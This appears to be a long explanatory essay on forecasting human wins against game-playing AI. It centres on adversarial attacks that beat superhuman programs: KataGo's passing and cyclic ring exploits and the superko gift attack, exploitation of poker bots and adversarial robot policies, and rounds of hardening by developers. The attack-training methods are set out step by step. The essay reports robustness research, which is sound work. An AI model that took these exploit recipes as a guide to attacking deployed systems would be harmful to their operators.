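David Levy's bet is a good test of forecasting by dividing a player's rating lead by the programs' yearly gain. When he won the bet in 1978, he was at least 350 points ahead of Chess 4.7. Under the trend fitted earlier, programs gained 53 points a year, so they needed at least six and a half years to catch him. He lost to a program after 11 years. Kasparov's 120-point lead should have lasted 2.4 years at 50 points a year, but it lasted 1.25 years.

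The formula fails when the human win depends on something that general progress does not improve. People can still beat KataGo by exploiting a flaw. A physical limit can have the same effect, since better tactics will not help a table-tennis robot whose arm cannot reach the ball in time. Engineers can sometimes work around such limits. The motion sensor on MAVLab's drone could measure accelerations only up to 16 times gravity, and hard turns overloaded it, causing both of the time-trial program's crashes. The team programmed the drone to use predicted values whenever the sensor failed, and it completed all three of its flights with this correction.

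| Person's win | Size of the lead | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Levy over Chess 4.7, 1978 | at least 350 Elo points | 11 years |
| Tinsley over Chinook, 1992 | 18 Elo points | 24 months |
| Kasparov over Deep Blue, 1996 | 120 Elo points | 15 months |
| Arimaa players over all programs, from 2004 | large at first | 11 years |
| Professionals over Claudico, 2015 | 9 chips a hand, possibly luck | 20 months |
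| Dębiak over OpenAI, 2025 | one place, 9.5% | 12 months |
| Kim over TII's drone, hangar tests | 0.22 seconds a lap | a later version also lost |
| Kim over TII's drone, January 2026 | one heat in nine | no rematch known after 10 months |

The table mostly supports the idea. Four narrow wins lasted no more than two years, while the two wins over much weaker machines lasted 11 years. Kim's hangar win is the exception, because he led by only a little but still won the next time. A2RL allowed only one camera, whereas the hangar drone had used a stereo pair, but the drone still couldn't recover from a crash. Swift had the same weakness in 2022. This fits the explanation that Kim kept winning because the flaw persisted.

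Eight cases are too few to prove the rule, and several are debatable. Levy and the Arimaa players also faced fewer serious challenges than Kasparov did, which may have prolonged their success. A forecaster can still use the table as a starting point. Five of the narrow human wins were followed by a later meeting, and the machine won four of those meetings. Laplace's rule then gives (4 + 1) / (5 + 2), or a 71% chance that the machine will win the next such rematch. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because people remember a champion's win better when a famous defeat follows it.

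In a rematch between Kim and TII's drone, the drone's chances would depend mainly on how often it finishes. The team does not have to teach it to recover. If Kim always finishes and the drone wins whenever it does, a drone that completes half its heats has an even chance of winning a best-of-nine match, and one that completes 70% has about a 90% chance.

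## Finding a weakness in a system that beats champions

Match results and ratings measure how well a machine plays on average. To find out whether any person could beat it, someone has to search for the opponent it plays worst against.

### Best responses and exploitability

A *best response* to a fixed way of playing is whatever strategy scores highest against it. *Exploitability* measures how much that strategy gains:

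exploitability = best response's average payoff − value of the game

The value of the game is the average payoff the same side would get if both sides played perfectly. In rock-paper-scissors it is zero if a win counts as 1, a tie as 0 and a loss as −1.

Suppose a player chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always makes the same choice gets these payoffs:

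| Opponent's choice | Against rock (50%) | Against paper (25%) | Against scissors (25%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −0.25 | +0.25 | 0 |
| Paper | +0.50 | 0 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| Scissors | −0.50 | +0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |

Mixing the three choices cannot beat the best of them, so the opponent's best response is to play paper every time. The player's exploitability is 0.25 − 0 = 0.25 per game, which gives the opponent an expected score of 62.5%, equivalent to a lead of 89 Elo points. A player who mixes all three choices equally has exploitability 0, and one who always plays rock has exploitability 1.

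The averages in the last column add up to zero, so a rating from a tournament against one opponent of each kind would not reveal the weakness. Always playing paper is the best response here, but it is a bad strategy in general because it loses every game against an opponent who always plays scissors.

Nobody can calculate a best response in a game as large as Go, but any opponent that beats a machine sets a lower limit on its exploitability. If a game has no draws and perfect play gives both sides equal chances, an opponent that wins a share w of its games gains 2w − 1 per game. A 97% win rate means an exploitability of at least 0.94. An opponent that fails to win sets no upper limit, because a better one may exist.

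### Why self-play can leave weaknesses

A program that trains against itself can fail to find its own mistakes, even though its opponent improves whenever it does. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a program that always plays rock learns to switch to paper, then to scissors, and then back to rock. Each version beats the one before it but is just as easy to exploit.

Some idealised forms of self-play avoid this problem. For example, if each new version learns to beat the average of all earlier versions, that average gradually approaches play that no opponent can exploit. Training a Go program in practice does not guarantee this.

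Self-play teaches a program only about positions that its own games reach. If both sides misjudge a rare formation, neither will try to build it or punish it. Wang and colleagues point out that self-play tends to find the easy exploits and train the program to resist them. The remaining weaknesses should therefore be hard to find, though they may be easy to use once found.

### People probing for mistakes

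The easiest way to search for a weakness is to let people play the machine and try odd things. Chess players developed *anti-computer play* early. Programs of the 1970s calculated short sequences accurately but could search only a few moves ahead, so people did best by keeping the position closed and preparing slow plans. David Levy mostly played this way when he won his bet by beating Chess 4.7 in 1978. He lost only the fourth game, in which he tried a sharp gambit instead.

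Such methods occasionally worked against much stronger programs. In 2008 the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura blocked the whole board in a three-minute game against Rybka, which was already rated above any person. Rybka's evaluation put it ahead, so it gave up material to avoid the draw that follows fifty moves without a capture or pawn move. Nakamura won after 271 moves. One very fast game does not show how often this would have worked, and deeper search made such wins rarer.

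OpenAI tested its programs for Dota 2 on a much larger scale. Dota 2 is a fantasy battle game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. OpenAI's first bot played only a one-against-one version. According to ONE Esports, it debuted at a tournament in 2017, where it beat Danil Ishutin, a professional known as Dendi. Visitors to the tournament soon found ways to beat the bot. In Dota 2, each side has computer-controlled soldiers that march down the map. One trick was to get dozens of the bot's soldiers to chase the player while the player's own soldiers wore down the bot's tower.

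A five-hero version, OpenAI Five, followed in 2018. OpenAI (2018) reports that it won a best-of-three match against a team of five people, four of whom had played professionally. The program normally chose its own heroes. Irpan (2019) explains that one 2018 version estimated its chances of winning with every possible line-up and picked each hero to leave itself least exploitable. A pool of 17 heroes allows 9,801,792 line-ups, few enough for a computer to check them all. The people won the third game, in which the program lost this protection because the audience deliberately picked bad heroes for it.

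In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the world champion team, in two straight games. OpenAI then opened the program to the public for four days. The aim, according to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), was to find out whether creative or unfamiliar play could beat it consistently. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports 7,215 wins and 42 losses, a win rate of 99.4%. Packt Hub (2019) adds that people abandoned 3,140 of the games the program won. Without those, the record is 4,075 wins and 42 losses, or 99.0%.

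The distribution of the losses matters more than the percentage. GamesBeat reports that people needed 459 games to win their first. One team then won ten games, and three others each won three in a row, so four teams account for at least 19 of the 42 human wins. If every team had had the same 1% chance of winning each game, a team would have won three given games in a row about once in a million tries.

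ONE Esports reports that the ten wins came in a row and that the team always relied on split-pushing, attacking in several places at once to spread the defenders. A team needs about a 74% chance of winning each game to have even a 5% chance of winning ten straight. This team was unlikely to be so much better than OG at ordinary Dota 2, so it had probably found something the program handled badly. The public games ended too soon to show how many other teams could have copied the method.

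### Calculated opponents in poker

People try only the strategies they think of. If researchers can query a program to find out what it would do, they can calculate a strong reply instead.

Two-player limit hold'em, the game that Cepheus plays, has about 10^14 decision points, and researchers can calculate a best response to a program that plays it. No-limit hold'em has more than 10^160 decision points in the version used for computer tournaments, so they have to approximate. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, introduced a quick method, local best response. It has three steps:

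1. Start with all 1,326 possible two-card hands as equally likely for the program, leaving out those that contain a card already in view.
2. After each of the program's actions, ask how often it would act that way with each hand, and update the probabilities.
3. Choose the bet with the highest expected payoff, assuming that nobody bets again afterwards.

A program that calls every bet shows what a best response looks like. The best reply is to wait until all the cards are out and then bet everything whenever the chance of winning is above one half. This happens in half the hands. The bettor wins three quarters of them and loses one quarter, so with a stack of 200 big blinds (the larger forced bet) the average gain is

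½ × (¾ − ¼) × 200 = 50 big blinds per hand

Local best response wins only 34, because it bets everything as soon as it is ahead and sometimes falls behind later. If it waits until the last two betting rounds, it wins 49.

Lisý and Bowling used the method on four programs, including the second- and third-placed entries in the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition, where the top three had finished within 0.024 big blinds per hand of each other. Against local best response, all four lost at least 3.18 big blinds per hand, while a player who folded every hand would lose only 0.75. The runner-up, Slumbot, also proved more exploitable than Act1, which it had beaten in direct play.

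Most of the weakness came from treating groups of similar hands as identical, which the programs did to make the game small enough to solve. A fifth program kept all the hands distinct but considered only a few bet sizes. When local best response used the same few sizes against it, local best response lost 0.54 big blinds per hand, although a true best response would have won 0.09. With 56 sizes, local best response won 2.4. The same program could therefore look unbeatable or very weak depending on which bets the researchers tried.

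People may not find the weakness in a highly exploitable program. The four professionals who beat Claudico in 2015 won about 0.09 big blinds per hand. If Claudico was as exploitable as these programs, the professionals won about 3% of what was available. Unlike local best response, they could not look up what the program would do with each possible hand.

### A learned best response in Go

The poker method relies on rules of thumb that do not work in other games. *Approximate Exploitability*, by Timbers, Bard and colleagues, replaces them with a neural network that learns by playing against the program being tested. A tree search then uses the network's estimates and the probabilities the program assigns to its own next move. In seven games small enough to solve exactly, the method found between 95% and 99.9% of the true exploitability.

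Timbers and colleagues then trained opponents against two AlphaZero-style Go programs. The stronger program won about 77% of its games against the weaker one, a lead of 207 Elo points. However, the trained opponents won roughly 40% of their games against the stronger program and 20% against the weaker one. A developer who compared the programs only by playing them against each other would have picked the one with the larger known weakness.

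The opponent did better when it first played a program that barely searched and then faced more search in stages, from 1 simulation per move up to 800. Wang and colleagues put its win rate at 90% against a program without search and 65% against one with 800 simulations. They estimate that the 800-simulation program's strength was between that of a top-300 professional and slightly above that of the best human player, so this experiment alone does not prove that a clearly superhuman Go program has such a weakness.

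### Opponents that win without playing well

An opponent trained against one fixed program may become good at the game, or may learn only to make that program fail. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) found clear cases of the second outcome among simulated robots.

In one game, a humanoid robot tries to run past another to a finish line. A blocker trained by self-play stopped the runner 47% of the time. Gleave and colleagues trained a new blocker with less than 3% as many training steps as the runner, and it won 86% of the time. It stayed on the ground in contorted positions, and the sight of it made the runner fall over or veer off course.

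They tested this explanation by hiding the blocker's position from the runner. The blinded runner won 99% of its games against the contorted blocker but only 22% against the normal one. Blockers that moved at random or lay still won less than 1% of their games, so strange behaviour alone was not enough. The contorted blocker had learned the particular postures that the runner could not handle.

Another way to find weaknesses is to search for situations that a program handles badly, rather than for an opponent that beats it. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes a method that varies the starting positions in simulated football. It divides the pitch into 160 areas by the ball's location and keeps the positions in which a program called TiZero does worst compared with other programs. This gives developers a map of the program's mistakes, but it requires a simulator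 in which they can set up any position. An opponent in a real match would still have to find a way to reach those positions.

### How Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo

None of the simulated robots was better than a person at anything. Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because it was the strongest publicly available Go program and they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit.

They call the program under attack the victim. They allowed themselves to show its neural network any position and see the output, but not to read the network's internal settings. The victim stayed the same while the attacker learned. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has this much access, as Shin Jin-seo did before his handicap match.

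Training followed the usual self-play recipe with four changes:

1. **The opponent.** The attacker played against KataGo instead of a copy of itself.
2. **The lessons.** It learned only from its own turns. Learning from KataGo's turns as well would have taught it to imitate KataGo.
3. **The search.** When looking ahead, an ordinary program assumes that its opponent thinks as it does. The attacker used its own network for its own moves and KataGo's network for KataGo's moves, so it could look for lines in which KataGo would go wrong.
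4. **The order of opponents.** A beginner that always loses to a champion learns little. The attacker therefore started against early versions of KataGo and moved to a later one once it won more than half its games. After reaching the newest version, it faced more and more search, up to 131,072 visits per move.

The look-ahead was approximate because it treated KataGo as choosing moves without search. Simulating KataGo's full search would have been more accurate, but against a victim using 4,096 visits, the attacker's own search would have needed about 4,096 times as much computation.

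### The passing trick

The first attacker won 1,047 of 1,048 games against the newest KataGo network playing without search. Training the attacker took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one graphics chip, compared with at least 15,881 days for KataGo, so the attacker needed at most 0.13% as much computation.

The attacking program's games look absurd to a Go player. It secures one corner, lets KataGo take the rest of the board, scatters a few stones in KataGo's territory, and passes. KataGo passes too, which ends the game, and loses when the score is counted.

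*Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) explains how the scoring rules produce this result. The computer rules remove only stones that would die even if their owner tried to save them and the opponent kept passing. The attacker's scattered stones do not meet this test, so they stay on the board. An empty area counts for a player only if all the stones it touches are that player's. KataGo's huge territory touches a few of the attacker's stones, so it counts for nobody, while the attacker's corner counts in full.

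KataGo could have won easily by playing on and capturing the stones. After its last move, it estimated that it had more than a 99.5% chance of winning and would win by an average of 134.5 points, but it was one move away from losing by about 86.

Some Go players objected that this was not a real weakness, because two people would have agreed that the scattered stones were dead and given KataGo the win. The objection is fair if the question is whether KataGo understands Go as people play it. But KataGo had trained under computer scoring rules more often than under any others, and it was set to use them in these games. A forecasting question that specified computer scoring would have to count the attacker's wins.

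The trick was also easy to defeat. With only 8 visits per move, KataGo won about 85% of its games against the standard attacker, and at 32 visits the attacker could not exploit it at all. When Wang and colleagues stopped KataGo from passing while unsettled points remained, the attacker lost every game.

### The cyclic attack

They repeated the training against this patched version. The new attacker cost 2,223 chip-days, 14% of KataGo's training, and found a much deeper weakness.

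| KataGo's search per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

The first two rows are for the patched program and the others for the ordinary one, which lost 97.3% of 1,000 games at 4,096 visits. The attacker used 600 visits in every game. The last row covers just 50 games, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 84%, so the attacker was still the favourite. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

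The attack depends on how captures work in Go. Connected stones form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its *liberties*. A player captures an opponent's group by filling all its liberties. A group is permanently safe if it encloses two separate spaces that the opponent can never fill.

The attacker proceeds in four stages:

1. It places a small group in one part of the board, where it looks doomed.
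2. KataGo surrounds that group. Its surrounding stones link up into a ring.
3. The attacker slowly builds a second wall outside the ring, often using moves that KataGo ignores because it is far ahead.
4. When the ring has no escape, the attacker fills its last liberties and captures it. The loss is so large that it decides the game.

KataGo mistakenly treats the ring as safe when it is in danger. In one game that Wang and colleagues analysed, the attacker began the inner group at move 20 and started the encirclement at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a move that a player with a few months' experience might have found. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and collapses shortly before the capture, often only one move before.

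A further test showed that the ring itself causes the error. The researchers took positions with a ring and changed one or two stones so that the ring was no longer closed. This did not affect the safety of any group, the best move or who was ahead, yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. The differences were concentrated in a few parts of one of the network's late layers. David Wu, KataGo's developer, suggested that programs of this kind have trouble judging ring-shaped groups, which are normally very rare. His explanation fits the limits of self-play, although the tests do not show exactly how the network goes wrong.

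More search makes KataGo less vulnerable to the attack but does not fully protect it. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo had made the losing move with 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. The fully trained attacker set deeper traps, and KataGo's losing mistake came on average about eight moves before the capture instead of six. In five positions from this attacker's games against KataGo with a million visits, KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

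### A novice beats the attacker

Tony Wang, a member of the team and a novice at Go, played the attackers to test whether they were simply stronger Go players than KataGo. According to *Human games*, a page on the project's website, he beat the cyclic attacker by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in the other, and beat the passing attacker by more than 250 points both times.

Two games alone are weak evidence, but the team also ran the cyclic attacker on a public Go server for a month. It played more than 2,300 games and earned a rank of about 17 kyu, a novice's level. Its wins over KataGo therefore reflect non-transitivity rather than greater skill.

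The attacker had no model of its human opponents and looked ahead as if they were KataGo, so it might have done somewhat better with an accurate model. The difference was probably not large, since the attacker did poorly even against some other versions of KataGo.

### From one program to others, and to people

A weakness found in only one network would matter little for forecasting whether people can beat Go programs, so Wang and colleagues tried the cyclic attacker, without further training, against two other superhuman programs. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). Those rates are low, but the best professionals would struggle to win one game in a hundred against these programs, and the attacker was a novice-level player that chose its moves as if its opponent would play like KataGo.

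A person who understood the idea did much better. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, studied the attacker's games and then played without any help from a computer:

| Opponent | Pelrine's result |
|---|---|
| JBXKata005, a version of KataGo and the strongest bot then available on the KGS server | Won 14 of 15 |
| JBXKata005 with a handicap of 3, 5 or 9 stones | Won with each handicap |
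| Leela Zero, 4,096 visits | Won 6 of 9 |
| KataGo and Leela Zero, 100,000 visits | Beat both |

Pelrine captured the ring even in the one game he lost to JBXKata005, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. The 95% confidence interval for his win rate against it is 68% to nearly 100%, so luck cannot explain the score.

In the most striking game, Pelrine gave a version of KataGo nine stones and won. Shin needed two stones from KataGo to win two games out of three. A professional who received nine stones would almost never lose to anyone. Handicap stones add to a player's lead, but they do not help a program detect that its ring is in danger.

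Other people have since used the attack against ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt, so several AlphaZero-style programs built by different teams share the weakness.

Pelrine would still lose an ordinary game to any of these programs. He played his wins unaided, but he used a method that a machine had to discover first. A question about whether any person can beat these programs now needs to specify whether opponents may study computer-generated attacks. If it barred them from doing so, it would have excluded his wins.

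### What a failed search is worth

KataGo came out in 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals used it as a training partner. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody exploited either weakness before their work in 2022. Three years of public play were therefore weak evidence that KataGo had no serious flaw. Most users were trying to learn good moves, so they were unlikely to think of an attack that begins with bad ones.

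Automated searches for weaknesses can also stop too early. After 220 million of its 545 million training steps, the second attacker consistently beat KataGo when KataGo played without search, but almost never won when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits. Researchers who ran out of money at that point could have concluded that search made KataGo safe.

To put a number on a failed search, a forecaster needs two estimates: p, the chance beforehand that a usable weakness exists, and d, the chance that the search would have found it. The chance that a weakness exists, given that the search found nothing, is

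p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Suppose the probability p that the system has a weakness is 80%. If a search with a 50% chance of finding an existing weakness finds nothing, p falls only to 0.4 / 0.6 = 67%. If the search had a 90% chance, p falls to 0.08 / 0.28 = 29%.

The estimate of d should be low if people only played the program in public. It should be higher if researchers trained attackers against a copy, gave them a substantial share of the program's own training budget, and tried again after blocking the first attack. The search must also cover the version named in the question. Some attacks that worked on an early KataGo network failed against later ones, and the final attacker did poorly against one of the earliest networks, so failing to find a weakness in one version is only partial evidence about the next.

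## Deciding whether the weakness can be repaired

Developers usually try to remove a weakness once they learn of it, so a forecaster needs to know whether the repair stops only the known attack or also the next one that somebody trains. KataGo is the best-studied case. Tseng and colleagues, who include several of the people who found the cyclic attack, tested three ways of protecting Go programs against it. They considered Go a favourable case for defence because an attacker can only make legal moves and people can easily teach a novice to defend against the attack.

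### Training on examples of the attack

In December 2022 KataGo's developer, David Wu, began starting 0.08% of the program's self-play games from positions based on the cyclic attack, in which KataGo misjudges the safety of a ring of its own stones. The share rose to a few tenths of a percent as Go players found other versions of the ring. This training worked against the original attacker. The website *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that KataGo's May 2023 network, playing without any search, beat that attacker in 94.1% of 2,000 games.

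Attackers that trained further against the new networks did much better. Wang and colleagues' retrained attacker won 47% of its games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues trained two attackers against the December 2023 network. One built a new version of the ring and won 65% of its games at 4,096 visits. The other used what they call the gift attack, which needs no ring, and won 91% at 512 visits.

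The gift attack uses superko, a rule that forbids any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board. The attacker arranges its stones so that KataGo needlessly lets it capture two stones. KataGo then needs to capture one stone back, but superko forbids the move. One of the attacker's dead groups comes back to life, which is disastrous for KataGo. A person could avoid this by not giving up the two stones.

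In February 2024, Wu added positions from both attackers to KataGo's training. By May, the ring attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker lost all of its 200 games at 512 visits. Repairing the weaknesses that these two known attacks exploited therefore took about three months.

Tseng and colleagues next retrained an older attacker against the May 2024 network. The retraining took 293 chip-days, or 0.7% of the 41,511 chip-days they estimate for training KataGo. The new attacker used a larger, oblong ring and won 75% of its games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. Its training took 9% as much computing as KataGo's, including the earlier training it built on.

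### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu could repair an attack only after someone had found it. Tseng and colleagues tried to find and repair attacks in advance by automating both attack and defence. They trained a 2022 KataGo network against the original attacker until it stopped improving, then trained the attacker against the hardened network, and repeated the cycle nine times. In each round of defence, the network played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself to preserve its ordinary Go skill.

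Each hardened network quickly learned to beat the attacker it trained against in more than 95% of games at 256 visits. Defence also took about one-eighteenth as much computing as attack, 282 chip-days compared with 5,114 over nine rounds of each. But the last attacker, which trained after the last defence, still won 59% of its games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. That attacker's training used 26% as much computing as the network's.

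All nine attackers used rings, which differed in size, location and the stones inside. A person who knows how to beat one of these attackers could almost certainly beat them all, but what the network learned about one kind of ring did not carry over well to others. Wu explains why in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the experiments. Rings vary in size, in whether the group inside is alive, dead or undecided, and in how many liberties each group has. These features combine into an enormous number of cases, and self-play rarely produces any of them. An attacker settles on one case that works and never finds the others, so repairing that case leaves the network vulnerable to the others.

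The hardening also made the program somewhat weaker in normal games. The 2022 network that Tseng and colleagues started from beat the final hardened version in 66% of games when both used 4,096 visits, a lead of about 115 Elo points. A developer who mainly wants the strongest program in normal games therefore has a reason to limit the hardening.

### Replacing the network

Another possible cause was the type of neural network. KataGo used a convolutional network, in which each layer passes information only between neighbouring points on the board. In a 2023 discussion of the attack, Wu suggested that such a network counts a group's liberties by adding up partial counts along its connected stones. In a large ring, these counts could circulate and include the same liberties several times. Wu was more than 70% confident that this was broadly right, but would not guess whether another type of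 network would do better.

Tseng and colleagues replaced the convolutional part of the network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, and trained it from scratch by self-play. It won two of three games against professionals, and they estimate that it reached top human level at 32,768 visits. An attacker retrained against it won 78% of its games at 65,536 visits. The original attacker, which had never played it, still won 2.5% at 512 visits.

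Convolution is therefore not the only cause. The flaw may come from self-play or from neural networks in general. Tseng and colleagues also found that more training of the same kind did not help. The transformer became vulnerable early in its training and showed no sign of becoming less vulnerable as its play improved.

Including the training it inherited, the attacker used 4.7 times as much computing as the transformer. The retraining alone took 409 chip-days, compared with 563 for the transformer. The transformer result therefore does not show that such networks can be attacked with little computing. A much deeper transformer might also do better.

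### How much the defences helped

The defended networks were harder to beat, especially when they searched more. The last column of this table shows how many Elo points a network gained against the attacker each time its search doubled, calculated from the change in win rate.

| Network and attacker | Attacker's win rate with less search | With more search | Elo gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
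| KataGo 2022, original attacker | 97% at 4,096 visits | 72% at 10 million | 39 |
| KataGo December 2023, ring attacker | 65% at 4,096 | 27% at 65,536 | 70 |
| KataGo May 2024, ring attacker | 75% at 4,096 | 56% at 65,536 | 37 |
| After nine rounds, last attacker | 59% at 4,096 | 42% at 65,536 | 30 |
| After nine rounds, separate attacker | 81% at 512 | 4% at 4,096 | 268 |

The calculation compares the attacker's odds of winning at the two levels of search:

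gain per doubling = 400 × log₁₀(odds with less search / odds with more search) / number of doublings

For the May 2024 network, the odds fell from 0.75/0.25 = 3 to 0.56/0.44 = 1.27 over four doublings, which gives 400 × log₁₀(3/1.27) / 4 = 37 Elo points per doubling.

The KataGo project estimates on its website that doubling the speed is worth 150 to 250 points in games between its own networks. The comparison is rough because that estimate comes from games with hundreds of visits, and the gain shrinks at higher levels. Still, extra search helped much less against the first four attackers than in ordinary games, and at least as much against the attacker in the last row.

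That attacker provides the best evidence for the defence. Tseng and colleagues trained it separately, without access to the networks from the intermediate rounds, and its progress stalled at a 4% win rate against 4,096 visits. But this result alone doesn't show that enough search makes the hardened network safe. The last of the nine attackers also trained against no more than 512 visits, and it won 42% of its games at 65,536. Attackers can also improve suddenly, as the original one did after a long period of failing against deep search.

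Search had a similar partial effect in a card game made for AI competitions. In *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, Rubin (2026) trained attackers against the reigning champion program, which does not search, and against two versions of a new program that does. The attackers won about 90% of their games against the champion, but only 62% and 69% against the versions with search. Rubin did not train attackers against the new program's strongest settings.

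### KataGo networks since May 2024

The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. They left out a larger type of network that KataGo released that month because including it would have required changes to their software. The KataGo website lists further strong networks from March and April 2026. *Transformers are here*, by the Go analysis company AI Sensei, reports that KataGo has since released a design based on transformers.

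Nobody seems to have published an attack on any of these networks. Shin Jin-seo's two wins in July 2026 don't settle the matter, because he relied on a handicap and simple positions instead of trying to build a ring.

Researchers retrained attackers against five defended or redesigned networks: KataGo's from May 2023, December 2023 and May 2024, the one hardened over nine rounds, and the transformer. Each time, the attacker won at least 47% of its games against a network using 4,096 visits or more. As a starting estimate, Laplace's rule gives a (5 + 1) / (5 + 2), or 86%, chance that a similar effort would do as well against the next network.

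That figure is probably too high, since four of the five cases are versions of KataGo and the newest networks are larger and have trained for longer. About 75% seems reasonable. The chance that somebody will make the attempt and publish it by a given date is much lower.

### The dispute over "superhuman"

People disagree about whether a program can be superhuman if a coached amateur can beat it. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an essay from February 2023, argues that it cannot. It points out that players have always prepared with books, friends and computers, and that someone who beats Magnus Carlsen by memorising a computer's refutation of one of his favourite openings has still beaten him. Kellin Pelrine also learned an idea from a machine, but he had to apply it himself in positions that nobody had prepared.

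A reader objected that this preparation was extreme. The search for the attack had used 7% to 14% as much computing as KataGo's training, and it could query a copy of KataGo at any time. The reader thought that if someone beat Carlsen after playing millions of training games against a perfect simulation of him, it would be unclear whether the person or the computer had won.

The author replied that Carlsen must have flaws too, but only someone close to his level could exploit them, whereas a much weaker player can exploit KataGo's. This seems right, and it is the essay's strongest point. Ordinary preparation narrows the gap between players of similar strength, but it does not let an amateur give a champion nine stones and win, as Pelrine did against KataGo.

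The case for calling KataGo superhuman rests on its average-case strength. Wang and colleagues estimated that KataGo at 512 visits is more than 500 Elo points above the best person, which implies an expected score of about 95%. Wu estimated that large rings in danger probably occur in fewer than one ordinary game in a thousand. A professional deciding whether KataGo's advice is better than a human teacher's can mostly ignore such a rare flaw.

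Tseng and colleagues propose a standard called human robustness. A program meets it if a person of ordinary skill could never consistently and deliberately do much better, even if an observer who knew in advance when the program was about to blunder let the person play that move instead. KataGo fails because an amateur would capture the group inside the ring before it became dangerous. A program could pass and still lose to a stronger opponent, as long as the losses did not come from mistakes that an ordinary player would avoid.

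The wording of a forecast should make clear which of these claims it is about:

| Wording | Answer for KataGo |
|---|---|
| Its rating from ordinary games is higher than any person's | Yes |
| It would beat the world champion in an even match if the champion could not study computer-generated attacks | Almost certainly |
| No person can win more than one game in ten against a fixed version, after any preparation | No in 2022, unknown for the networks of 2026 |
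| It never loses through a blunder that an ordinary player would avoid | No as of May 2024, unknown since |

Tseng and colleagues report that a human expert could also carry out attacks on the defended networks, so the third answer was probably still "no" in 2024. A forecaster can give the first wording a probability close to 100% and ignore news of another attack. Under the third wording, the forecast depends mainly on how many people will look for an attack and how much computing power they will have.

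### Games in which the possible loss has a limit

The essay's readers also objected to its original wording, which described Go as "unsolved". A game is *solved* when someone has proved what happens under perfect play. Chess programs are far better than people, though nobody has solved chess. But a proof is still useful to a forecaster because it sets a limit on what any opponent could achieve, even with attacks nobody has thought of, which no number of victories can do.

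Draughts was proved in 2007 to be a draw if both sides play perfectly. Chinook's makers calculated the result of every position with ten or fewer pieces, then searched from the starting position until the lines of play needed for the proof reached positions with known results. A program that follows the proof is sure of at least a draw, but it may fail to beat weak players whom another program would beat.

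No such guarantee is possible for a single session of poker, where luck decides many hands. Cepheus's developers calculated in 2015 that a perfect opponent would win about 0.001 big blinds per hand from it, on average, at two-player limit hold'em. The no-limit programs that Lisý and Bowling tested a year later lost at least 3.18 big blinds per hand, more than 3,000 times as much.

A loss of 0.001 big blinds is too small for a person to detect. Results in this game typically vary by about five big blinds per hand (one standard deviation). To be 95% sure of being ahead, even the perfect opponent would need about

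(1.64 × 5 / 0.001)² ≈ 67 million hands

At 200 hands an hour for 12 hours a day, that would take about 77 years. This is why people call the game essentially solved, even though Cepheus is not quite perfect.

These methods depend on the size of the game. Draughts has about 5 × 10^20 possible positions and Go has more than 10^170. Nobody has a comparable proof for Go on a full-size board, so forecasts about its worst case must rely on searches for weaknesses.

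### Fog of War chess

Some programs aim for play that is hard to exploit but don't prove how close they come. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) describes one called Obscuro, which plays Fog of War chess. In this game, players see only the squares their own pieces can move to, and they win by capturing the enemy king.

A good player of this game has to consider what the opponent knows and sometimes choose at random, or the opponent can learn to predict the moves. Obscuro chooses a move as follows:

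1. It keeps a list of all positions consistent with what it has seen, usually no more than a million, and picks a few hundred at random.
2. It builds a tree of continuations from these positions, including positions that the opponent might think possible.
3. It calculates an approximate *equilibrium* for the tree, a pair of strategies in which neither side could gain by changing its own.
4. It adds promising continuations and recalculates until its time runs out.
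5. It plays one of at most three leading moves, choosing at random only when it calculates that this is safe.

Obscuro won 97 of 100 games against players of varied strength. Zhang and Sandholm left out another 17 games for reasons such as lost connections or opponents who lost on purpose. Obscuro then beat the top-ranked player 16–4, with three minutes per side and two extra seconds per move. The 95% confidence interval for that score is 56% to 94%, so Obscuro was very probably the stronger player under those conditions. The match took two days, so the human had one night to study the first ten games.

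Zhang and Sandholm describe no experiments against an opponent trained to beat Obscuro, so these results don't show how it would do against one. They also acknowledge that their search is not always sound in theory. To keep the tree small, it drops positions that both players can rule out after a few steps of reasoning about each other's knowledge, and some of those positions could affect the best move.

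In one test, Obscuro scored 70% against a version of itself without the limits on random choice. The limits clearly help against that opponent, but they may also make Obscuro's moves easier to predict for someone who can study a copy. So although Obscuro has overtaken people in average-case strength, its worst case is as uncertain as KataGo's was before anyone trained an attacker against it.

### Questions to ask about a repair

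When a developer announces that a weakness has gone, these questions help to tell a quick patch from a flaw that will last:

- **Has anyone retrained an attacker against the repaired version?** A win over the old attacker is weak evidence. In one of the KataGo experiments, retraining raised an attacker's win rate from 0% to 92%.
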